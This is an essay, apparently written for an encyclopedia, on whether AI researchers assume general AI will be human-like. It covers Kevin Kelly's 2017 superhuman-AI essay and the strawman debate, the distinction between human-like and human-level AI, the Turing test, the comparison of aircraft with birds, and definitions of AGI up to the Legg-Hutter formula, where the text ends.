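# Do AI researchers assume that general AI will resemble human intelligence? The claim and the strawman charge

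## The dispute over what AI researchers assume

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that can do or learn a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates text. Researchers define it in different ways, and they disagree about whether human abilities should set the standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early argument for expecting superintelligence. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore start an "intelligence explosion".

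Some critics think the case for superintelligence rests on a mistaken assumption by AI researchers that a general AI will resemble human intelligence. Defenders answer that researchers don't assume this, or that the case doesn't depend on it. Either way, they say, the critics have refuted a strawman, a misstated or unrepresentative version of an opponent's position presented as the real one.

Some of the dispute comes from confusing "human-level" with "human-like". An AI is human-level at a task when it performs as well as people do, by whatever means. It is human-like when it resembles people in some respect, such as how it works inside. A pocket calculator is far above human level at long division, but it does not divide the way people do.

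### Kelly's essay

The criticism reached a large audience in April 2017, when Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, published the essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in Backchannel, an online technology magazine. *The AI Cargo Cult*, a notice from Long Now, a foundation Kelly co-founded, describes the essay as widely shared.

Kelly began with the question audiences most often asked him, which was whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take our jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. He replied that this scenario depends on five assumptions and that none of them yet had any evidence behind it. He countered them with five "heresies."

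| | Assumption behind the takeover scenario | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| 2 | We will make AI into "a general purpose intelligence, like our own" | Human minds are not general purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| 3 | We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
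| 4 | Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The two columns do not match exactly. Kelly answered the claim about exponential growth mainly by denying that there is a single scale on which AI could overtake us. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly knew of no evidence for ranking squirrels, octopuses and gorillas on one scale, and he thought the same about machines.

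Kelly expected a great variety of machine minds, most of them unlike ours. He compared AI to aircraft, whose inventors took inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in nature. He thought AI would develop the same way, and that "its alienness will be its chief asset". Many of the people who think he attacked a strawman would agree that advanced AI will be unlike a human mind. They disagree with him about who expects otherwise.

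Kelly ended by calling superhuman AI a religious idea rather than a scientific one. He compared its believers to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose followers waited for wartime aircraft to return with more goods. But he acknowledged that he could be wrong, put the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero, and said he shared the wider aims of the people who worry about it.

### "Like our own"

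The argument about researchers starts from the assumption that we will make AI into "a general purpose intelligence, like our own". "Like our own" could mean only that AI will be general in the way that human minds are, or that it will resemble the human mind in other ways as well.

Kelly's explanation fits the narrower reading. He wrote that people wrongly believe they have general-purpose minds, and that this belief "influences a commonly stated goal of AI researchers", namely AGI. He objected that human intelligence is a very specific kind, which evolved to keep one species alive on this planet, and that specialised machines would outperform one meant to do everything. He did not write in that passage that researchers copy the brain. He came closer to that claim when discussing silicon, but there he was describing a different group, the "Singularitans", his name for believers in a coming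 leap to superhuman AI, who he said expect to "make artificial minds that think like humans, only much smarter".

Kelly did not quite write that AI researchers assume general AI will resemble human intelligence. A reader can arrive at that claim by combining what he wrote about researchers with what he wrote about Singularitans. At least one sympathetic reader, a writer for *The New Atlantis*, went further than Kelly and concluded that, if Kelly was right, AI research would be "hamstrung by its commitment to *g*", the general factor that psychologists infer from the way people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Kelly had written about a goal, which the writer turned into a commitment to a theory of human intelligence.

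Kelly introduced the five assumptions as "buried in" a takeover scenario. He may have meant that the takeover cannot happen unless they are true, which could be correct even if no researcher had ever thought about them. Elsewhere in the essay, though, he wrote about what people believe, as when he said that believers in superhuman AI "assume intelligence will increase exponentially". Checking the first kind of claim requires analyzing the argument for superintelligence, while checking the second requires finding out what people think.

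### Whom Kelly names

Kelly named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates as people who believe that the takeover scenario could very well come true. None of them was then known mainly as an AI researcher. Hawking and Tegmark were physicists, Harris an author with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, Gates the co-founder of Microsoft, and Musk the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk came closest, as a patron of AI research. According to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), he had helped create the laboratory OpenAI in 2015 with the explicit goal of building superintelligence with safeguards.

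Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil appear later as two more believers. Bostrom, who taught philosophy at Oxford, made a graph that ranks minds along one line, from a small animal at the bottom to a genius near the top. Kurzweil is a borderline case of an AI researcher. Big Think introduced him as a futurist, while Marketing AI Institute listed him as a director of engineering at Google who worked on machine learning and AI.

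Kurzweil is also the only believer in the essay whom Kelly quotes at any length. Kelly had asked him for evidence of exponential progress. Kurzweil replied that AI improves one level at a time, that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, and that few levels remained before machines would be "comparable to what the neocortex can do", referring to the brain's outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and reasoning. He saw no reason to give up his forecast of 2029. So one person who worked on AI at a large company did measure it against the brain. But the quoted phrase is about performance, and Kelly used the email to dispute exponential growth, not to prove that anyone was modelling AI on people. The one pioneer of AI research whose ideas Kelly borrows is Marvin Minsky, whose picture of the human mind as a society of many smaller minds he uses to support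 his own argument.

Kelly's only other evidence about expert opinion was a panel of nine "gurus" who, he wrote, had recently agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. On his blog, The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) links to a video of the panel, which met in January 2017 at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the members. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell were professors of computer science, and Demis Hassabis ran the AI company DeepMind. The other six were Kurzweil, Bostrom, Musk, Harris, the philosopher David Chalmers and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Three of the nine were clearly AI researchers, or four if Kurzweil is counted.

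The organisers asked the panel what would be likely to happen "if we succeed in building human-level AGI". They also used "human-level" for that morning's session, on whether and how anyone would create such AI. The term sets a standard of performance, so all nine panellists could accept the view Kelly attributes to them and still disagree about whether the machine would resemble a person in any other way.

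Kelly cited no source for his claim that AI researchers assume general-purpose AI will be like human intelligence. The copy on The Technium has links for the panel, Bostrom's graph, a biologist's tree of life and an essay on possible minds, but the passage on AGI has no links and names no researcher. Part of the claim is almost certainly true, since researchers were trying to build very capable general systems. Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which disputes Kelly by name, describes the long-term goal of AI research as "human-level or superhuman intelligent machines". Kelly mainly needed a source for the other part of his claim, that researchers expected those systems to be like us.

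### The first replies

People were already arguing about what AI researchers think before Kelly joined in. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained in MIT Technology Review that a run of frightening headlines owed a great deal to Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a rejoinder in the same magazine, says Etzioni criticized Bostrom for relying mainly on surveys of researchers' opinions about when human-level AI would arrive, then tried to refute those surveys with one of his own. That argument was about how soon advanced AI would come and how dangerous it would be. Kelly raised the separate question of what kind of mind people had in view.

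The counter-charge first appeared in a reply to Kelly by Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* argued that all five of Kelly's counter-claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it need only outperform us. Felten objected that Kelly had refuted claims on which the idea of superintelligence does not depend, but did not use the word "strawman" or accuse Kelly of misreporting anyone. A blogger called Kaura argued similarly in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura conceded that intelligence has limits, that its growth may not be exponential and that no mind is perfectly general, but denied that a dangerous AI would have to think like a human.

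In the Slashdot discussion under *Wired Founding Editor Now Challenges 'The Myth of A Superhuman AI'*, one reader who sided with Kelly called "human intelligence" a strawman because computers lack human perceptions and biochemistry. Another called it "a pervasive strawman" to demand that an AI beat the average human at everything, when no individual human could pass the same test. Both objected to measuring AI against humans, and neither said anything about what researchers believe.

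Other Slashdot readers addressed the point more directly but disagreed. One rejected the assumption of exponential growth, writing "Nobody who knows anything says that", but accepted the one about general-purpose AI, writing "Of course we will" and reasoning that a phone is also a camera and a web browser. Another objected that Kelly was answering real people, namely Gates, Hawking and Musk.

Readers commenting on Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly* (2017) made the strawman charge without using the word. One wrote that an artificial human "is not even in consideration among serious researchers". Another thought Kelly's points were true but stale, because AI researchers and writers already know that intelligence is a collection of abilities. In this reader's view, Bostrom's earlier definition of a superintelligence as one that beats the best human brains "in practically every field" shows this. These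 comments are thin evidence about the field, since they include no survey and no statement by a working researcher beyond a passing reference to Kurzweil. Several commenters had only the excerpt on Boing Boing to judge from, because the link to Kelly's essay was broken.

Russell, a leading AI researcher, answered Kelly by attacking the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He did not say that Kelly had misdescribed what other AI researchers assume, although the same article disagrees with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had accused people worried about AI of projecting human motives onto machines. The strawman charge is thus easier to find in comment threads than in experts' replies. It may still be right, but nobody in this early exchange spelled it out.

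### Three ways to build a strawman

Logic textbooks usually describe only one form of straw man, in which a speaker distorts an opponent's claim, refutes the distorted version and claims to have refuted the opponent. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin (2006) added a second form, which doesn't involve distorting any particular argument. The speaker instead picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the whole opposition, as Brian Ribeiro (2008) summarises it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*. *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, by Aikin and John Casey (2014), calls these two forms the representational straw man and the weak man, and describes a third, the hollow man, in which the speaker invents the opposing view.

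In a representational straw man, a speaker misstates an opponent's view. For example, a resident asks the town council to lower the speed limit outside a school, and a councillor replies that it would be madness to ban cars from the town, which the resident never proposed.

Now suppose another supporter claims that slower traffic will cure asthma, and the councillor refutes him and declares the proposal dead. This is a weak man. The supporter exists and the refutation may be sound, but it leaves the argument about children's safety unanswered. It would be a hollow man if the councillor said that "some people" in this town think nobody should ever be in a hurry, when nobody in the town thinks so. Aikin and Casey regard the vague "some say" as a common sign of a hollow man.

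Any of the three charges might fit Kelly. If researchers aim at human-level AI and he reported that they aim at human-like AI, he misstated their views. If a few enthusiasts expect a machine version of human thought and he treated them as representative of the field, he picked a weak opponent. If nobody expects this, he invented his opponents. The passage on AGI looks like a hollow man because it refers only to unnamed "AI researchers", though such researchers may exist even if Kelly names none.

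Misrepresentation is not always a fallacy. Aikin and Casey give the example of a music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat. The teacher exaggerates so that the pupil will hear the fault. In their view, misrepresentation becomes a fallacy when a speaker uses it to end a discussion too early and to make the other side look incompetent. Kelly is a mixed case by that standard. He uses words like "myth" and "cargo cult", which suggest that believers in superhuman AI are not worth arguing with, but he also leaves the discussion open by admitting that he might be wrong.

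A reader also cannot settle the matter by studying Kelly's essay more closely. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that readers can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. To judge the charge against Kelly, a reader therefore needs to answer three questions.

The strawman charge against Kelly depends on whether any AI researcher holds that general AI will resemble human intelligence, and in what respect. If none does, Kelly's critics are right that he is attacking an invented position, known as a hollow man.

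The strawman charge depends partly on how common the view is in the field. If only a few researchers hold it, Kelly did not make it up, but he could still be accused of choosing easy opponents, unless those few are the people who make the case for superintelligence.

What researchers believe doesn't settle whether the argument for superintelligence requires general AI to resemble human intelligence. If the argument does require this, Kelly's criticism applies even to researchers who have never considered the question. If it doesn't, superintelligence would be just as possible even if Kelly were right about what every researcher assumes.

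## What "like human intelligence" can mean

An AI could be like human intelligence in at least five ways. It could work the same way inside, be good and bad at the same things, perform equally well, handle as many kinds of task, or want what people want. A researcher can expect one of these and reject the other four. Until critics say which one they mean, nobody can check their claim that AI researchers expect general AI to resemble human intelligence.

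### Five senses

Two systems have the same *inner workings* when they produce their behaviour by the same steps. How much has to match depends on how closely the systems are compared. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the question of when a machine is human-like. The computational level covers which problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and internal representations it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two people who do the same long division, one in pencil and one in chalk, follow the same algorithm in different materials.

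For this dispute, the match that matters is in the algorithm. Requiring the same physical material would rule out every silicon machine, and a match at the computational level is only a match in behaviour. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's standard for an algorithmic match requires two systems to follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call this "hard equivalence". They think that a brain and a current language model are unlikely to meet it and do not need to.

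An *ability profile* is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of task. *Level* is how well a system performs, by whatever means, on one task or on average over many. Suppose people score 20 out of 100 on mental arithmetic and 80 on following a conversation. A machine that scores 10 and 40 has the human profile at half the human level. A machine that scores 80 and 20 has the human average of 50 but the reverse profile.

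Level is hard to measure because a test score also depends on the conditions of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes from cognitive science the distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she did not follow the wording of the question. Comparisons between people and AI can be unfair in a similar way, for example when the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

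*Breadth* is how many kinds of task a system can do passably. A handyman who is mediocre at thirty trades has more breadth than a master violin maker, but none of his skills reaches the violin maker's level. Writers on AI often confuse breadth with level. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, complains that researchers have used "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, although the first term is about breadth and the second about level. He thinks the terms describe different things because people are not general intelligences.

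*Motives* are what a system tries to bring about. People want things such as food, company, status and the safety of their children. An AI could share these motives but be very bad at acting on them, or it could be extremely capable and want something no person has ever cared about.

### Which senses imply which

A perfect copy of the workings of a human mind would also resemble human intelligence in the other four senses, provided it included the parts of the mind that produce wants as well as the parts that reason, and ran at about the speed of the original. A mind that needs a year to answer a simple question does not perform at human level in any useful sense.

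Partial copies carry no such guarantee. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, borrow the idea of many simple units working in parallel from the nervous system, as *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* recounts. But a chess program built on such a network cannot hold a conversation.

A machine that equals people on one task, or on average, may still differ from them in its workings, profile of strengths and weaknesses, breadth and motives. If it matched people on every single task, it would also have the human profile and breadth, but it could still work by means no human uses. A machine with human breadth could be much better or much worse than people at the tasks it covers. Sharing human motives implies nothing about a machine's ability.

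These are points about logic. In practice, perhaps nobody can get the full set of human abilities without building something much like a brain, but that is an engineering claim and needs evidence.

### Human-like and human-level

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) have already drawn part of this distinction in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. They define human-like intelligence by comparable processes and human-level intelligence by comparable attainment. They call the two "logically independent" and blame some of the confusion about AGI on writers who use the terms interchangeably. They want researchers to aim for a human-inspired design, and they complain that definitions based on performance currently dominate the field.

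Ying and colleagues also separate human-like from human-level, but they define "human-like" by behaviour. They call a system human-like if its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers resemble those of a human population, even if it works differently inside or gets a lower score.

One study found that common tests of AI can reward the opposite of human-likeness. The researchers drew 30 items at random from each of nine tests, on topics such as moral judgement, irony and social reasoning, and put them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official "correct" answer only 69.7% of the time. On the test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A machine with a perfect score on these tests would answer quite differently from most people.

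A machine can meet one of the two definitions of "human-like" without meeting the other. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new experiments better than models designed for those experiments, so its behaviour is unusually human-like. But Richardson and colleagues doubt that it reaches its answers the way people do. They cite findings that Centaur often still predicts the human choices when experimenters delete the task instructions or replace them with misleading ones, which suggests that it doesn't use the meaning of the instructions.

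### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

In their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort the aims of AI research along two dimensions. Researchers can care about how a system thinks or how it acts, and they can judge it against people or against an ideal of rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
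| **Thinking** | Reproduce the steps of human thought | Reason by correct rules of inference |
| **Acting** | Behave as a person would | Choose the action with the best expected outcome |

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the thinking humanly approach when they built the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program. They cared less about whether it got the right answer than whether its steps matched the order and timing of those of people solving the same problem. Thinking rationally goes back to Aristotle's attempt to write down the forms of valid argument. Acting rationally sometimes involves no reasoning; for example, pulling a hand off a hot stove by reflex works better than deliberating about it.

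Only the "humanly" column requires AI to resemble people. Thinking humanly means working the way a human mind does, and acting humanly means behaving as people do, including having a similar profile of strengths and weaknesses. Researchers who aim for rationality have no reason to want either, and would want to avoid human error. Russell and Norvig judge that building systems that act rationally has been the prevailing approach for most of the field's history. One attraction of this approach is that engineers can define rationality mathematically and derive a design from the definition, which they mostly cannot do when the goal is to imitate people.

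The table doesn't cover level of ability, breadth or motives. A rational agent may be far more or far less capable than people, may do one thing or many, and may have almost any goal. So the table alone doesn't show whether researchers expect AI to be like us in those respects.

### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging machines against people in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper begins with a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, the machine tries to pass as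 a person.

The interrogator in Turing's imitation game sees only the answers. Turing wanted to allow machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. He then restricted the game to digital computers, but he did not restrict how they could be programmed. He also warned against giving much weight to the fact that computers and nerves both use electricity. He called this a "very superficial similarity" and noted that Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical computer.

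A machine that plays the imitation game well has to display human weaknesses as well as human strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a person would naturally give, so a machine that can add instantly has to hide that ability. The abilities it displays may therefore differ greatly from the ones it has.

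Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not worry anyone if a machine can play the imitation game well. He meant success in the game to be enough to show thinking, not a requirement for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same point against critics who find the test chauvinistic because it recognises only minds that can chat with us. So although Turing used human behaviour as evidence of intelligence, he did not assume that an intelligent machine would have to be like a person.

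The philosopher Ned Block questioned whether passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that produces a sensible reply to everything by looking it up in a vast stored list. It would behave like a person but have no intelligence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some theorists answer that no lookup table could pass in the actual world, and that Turing was talking about real machines. Block's example still shows that completely different processes could produce the same conversation.

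Language models have recently done well at versions of the game. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews experiments by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a persona. With their best prompt, the older GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has far less training text than English. In 36 games, 17 judges correctly picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. The judges erred most often when they relied on wording, for instance by treating slang as a sign of a person.

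Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result with GPT-4, which fooled only one participant. Temtsin suggested that models had passed other tests because of short time limits. Short limits can't explain the Finnish result, since those games had no limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The newer model is a likelier explanation, though 36 games are too few to rule out that judges could tell human from machine slightly better than chance.

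Segersven and Henttonen think such games measure whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Passing is evidence only about behaviour. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), researchers gave people and AI agents a set of psychological tasks and recorded how they went about them. On tasks where the two groups scored about equally, a statistical classifier could still use these records to tell them apart. Given a random person and a random agent, it would correctly identify which was which about 88% of the time. Extra training brought the agents closer to the human way of working but left a measurable gap.

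### Aircraft and birds

Kelly's comparison of AI with aircraft is an old one in AI. Russell and Norvig use it to explain why AI researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. They write that people learned to fly after engineers stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics, and that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building a machine that pigeons would mistake for another pigeon.

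The comparison between aircraft and birds shows that a machine can match and surpass an animal's performance without working the same way. An airliner flies faster, higher and farther than any bird and carries more. Anyone who says that a machine must think as we do to outperform us has to explain why thinking differs from flying in this respect.

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which argues for closer ties between AI and brain research, makes two complaints about the comparison with flight. One is that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and some engineers still do. This does little to weaken the comparison, because Kelly himself wrote that flapping wings had inspired the inventors, and a designer can learn from a bird without building one.

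The other, more serious complaint is that aeronautical engineers don't aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. Aircraft beat birds on the measures that airlines and air forces care about, and nobody minds that they fail on the rest. *A critique of pure learning* cites diving into water to catch a fish and dropping silently out of a tree onto a mouse. *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* finds that a clear gap remains between animals and modern aircraft, and suggests that biology could help aircraft cope with cluttered surroundings, gusts and damage. In the terms used above, aircraft exceed the bird's level on some tasks but lack its profile.

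*A critique of pure learning* argues that what people want from a so-called general AI is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine structured like a brain could supply it. This is close to what critics say researchers assume, but the paper argues for the view and describes the value of further brain research to AI as controversial. Advocates of NeuroAI also complain that most engineers in the field don't know how much AI owes to neuroscience, and that some who do know think it no longer matters. These complaints suggest that the field doesn't take a brain-like design for granted.

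The argument needs two premises. The first is that people want the whole human profile from AI, including the equivalents of catching fish. That is true of some goals, such as a household robot that can do whatever a person can, but not of others, such as a machine that proves theorems. The second is that similar abilities require similar structure, and animals provide some evidence against it. *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference* found that kea, a New Zealand parrot, can reason about probabilities flexibly, combining different kinds of information. Birds and humans last shared an ancestor at least 312 million years ago, and the kea's brain is much smaller than ours and has no layered cortex.

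Pigeons are a simpler example. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes a study in which trained pigeons sorted medical images into benign and malignant about as well as experienced pathologists, and evidence that pigeons recognise rotated objects by a more efficient process than ours. Each case covers only one or a few abilities, and bird brains still consist of neurons shaped by evolution, so neither shows that very different workings could yield the entire human profile. They do show that particular abilities, including a fairly abstract one, don't require the human design.

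### Five hard cases

Some real and imaginary minds resemble ours in one sense and differ in another.

| | Workings | Ability profile | Level | Breadth | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated human brain | Same | Same | Same, if it runs at normal speed | Same | Same at first |
| Chess program | Different | Different | Far higher, at chess only | Far narrower | No human motives |
| Octopus | Some shared biology | Different | No agreed overall ranking | Hard to compare | A few shared, such as hunger |
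| Language model trained on human text | Mostly different | Partly similar | Higher at some tasks, lower at others | Wide | Disputed |
| System that matches people on every test by alien means | Different | Same | Same | Same | Depends on the tests |

An emulated brain would be a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that brain does. If it worked, it would be the only entry in the table that is like us in every sense. The resemblance might fade, though, because a copy that can run a hundred times faster than the original, or that never gets hungry, may develop different abilities and wants.

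A chess program's skill at one task implies little about how closely it resembles human intelligence in other ways. Likeness to human intelligence isn't a single amount, as the octopus shows. It has neurons, as we do, but most of them are in its arms. It wants to eat and to avoid being eaten, so it arguably has more in common with us in its motives than a chess program does, yet it can't play chess.

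Language models are the most important case for present-day AI and the hardest to classify. They learn from human writing, so their output often sounds human and they can pass for people in conversation, but they probably work nothing like a brain. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Johnson's University of California account of the article, they grade AI by tiers of increasingly hard tasks and find that the best models have already passed the tier of Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems. They consider many features of human thought unnecessary for general intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reject their conclusion, partly because nobody can yet explain in detail how the models acquire their abilities. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge intelligence by performance or by process,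 so further test results are unlikely to settle it.

If the tests record only answers, the alien system matches people "on every test" and is indistinguishable from us in level, profile and breadth. Tests that also record timing and the order of steps, as those in *Process Matters* did, might reveal a difference. Some people would conclude from the system's strange workings that it isn't really intelligent. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists this error as "anthropocentric bias", which includes dismissing a capacity because a system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. The opposite error, anthropomorphism, would here mean inferring from the system's human answers that it must feel and want as we do.

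### Kelly's second and third assumptions

Kelly's second assumption, as worded on The Technium, is that we will make AIs into "a general purpose intelligence, like our own". The phrase "like our own" is ambiguous, just as "a waterproof jacket, like mine" may mean that both jackets are waterproof or that they look alike.

If "like our own" means only "general, as ours is", the strawman charge against Kelly is weak. Researchers who set out to build AGI are trying to build something with at least roughly the range of a human mind, and many say so. Kelly could be wrong that this is impossible, but that wouldn't mean he had misreported anyone's view.

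The strawman charge is much stronger if "like our own" means "similar to ours". Kelly would then be claiming that researchers assume AGI will resemble us in its workings, its profile of abilities or its motives. Wanting to build a machine with broad abilities does not require any of these assumptions, and Kelly's only evidence about researchers in that passage is that they want to build AGI.

Kelly's counter-claim, "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs," favours the reading about breadth. He predicts that AIs will resemble us in not being general, which would be an odd way to correct opponents whose mistake was to expect AI to resemble us.

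Kelly did overstate his opponents' position in another way, by exaggerating the level of ability it involves. He wrote that people tend to believe in an intelligence that "maximizes all modes of thinking", which he thought engineering trade-offs rule out. But a general AI could match people without maximising anything. For example, it could lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player.

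The same ambiguous attribution appears outside Kelly's essay. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* refers to "our aspiration of constructing AGI systems possessing humanoid intelligence" and finds in this aspiration the premise that human intelligence is the real kind. "Humanoid" could mean that a machine works the way human minds do, or only that it can do what humans do.

The third assumption, that "we can make human intelligence in silicon", could mean that a silicon machine will perform as well as people or that it will reproduce human thought. Kelly evidently meant the second, since he wrote of "silicon brains to hold human minds". But he attributed that hope to Singularitans, so a critic who attributes it to AI researchers in general needs evidence that Kelly didn't supply.

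Kelly disagreed with these believers. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so Kelly concluded that two very different physical systems can't be equivalent in real time, and that only brain-like tissue will produce very human-like thought.

Turing had attached the same condition in 1950, when he wrote that a digital computer could mimic any machine of a certain broad class if it had enough storage and worked quickly enough. Speed is therefore a real constraint, but Kelly drew too strong a conclusion from it. A slower method can keep up with a faster one if it runs on a fast enough machine, so whether silicon could run human thought in real time depends on how much computation a brain does and how fast the hardware is.

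Even if Kelly is right that silicon will never think as we do, we can't infer how well a general AI made of silicon will perform, only that its workings will be unfamiliar. Kelly seems to have accepted this, since he expected AIs to exceed us "in many dimensions" while denying that any single AI would do everything better.

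## How researchers define general AI

If researchers assume that general AI will resemble human intelligence, their definitions are a good place to look for that assumption, because a definition sets out what they would accept as general AI. Most definitions mention people, but mainly to set the level and breadth of ability that a machine has to reach.

### From Dartmouth to the job market

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". This list mentions humans only as the ones who can currently solve such problems.

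The founders also treated the human mind as a possible model. One of the proposal's seven topics is how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts, and elsewhere the founders speculate that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. The other topics, such as measuring how much calculation a problem requires, have no special connection with people. So the human mind was one source of ideas, but I don't think the proposal was a plan to copy it.

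In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, proposed a test for human-level AI that measures progress by the share of people's paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test ignores how a machine does the work, but it somewhat favours a human-like mix of abilities because employers designed the jobs for people.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a later version by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In Mann's "Economic Turing Test", an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say it has arrived once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

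The term AGI is older than Nilsson's test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any operation. This is one of the few definitions to mention the brain, but a machine could match the brain's complexity and speed and be organised quite differently. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

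According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the concept of general AI was inspired by *g*, the general factor psychologists use to describe human intelligence. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human intelligence tests. That counts against the *New Atlantis* writer's idea that the field is committed to *g*.

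### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the best-known definition that leaves people out. They began with people, though. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned that phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

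The symbols have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent, which is anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program, or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
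- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is an expected value because chance may affect what happens.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

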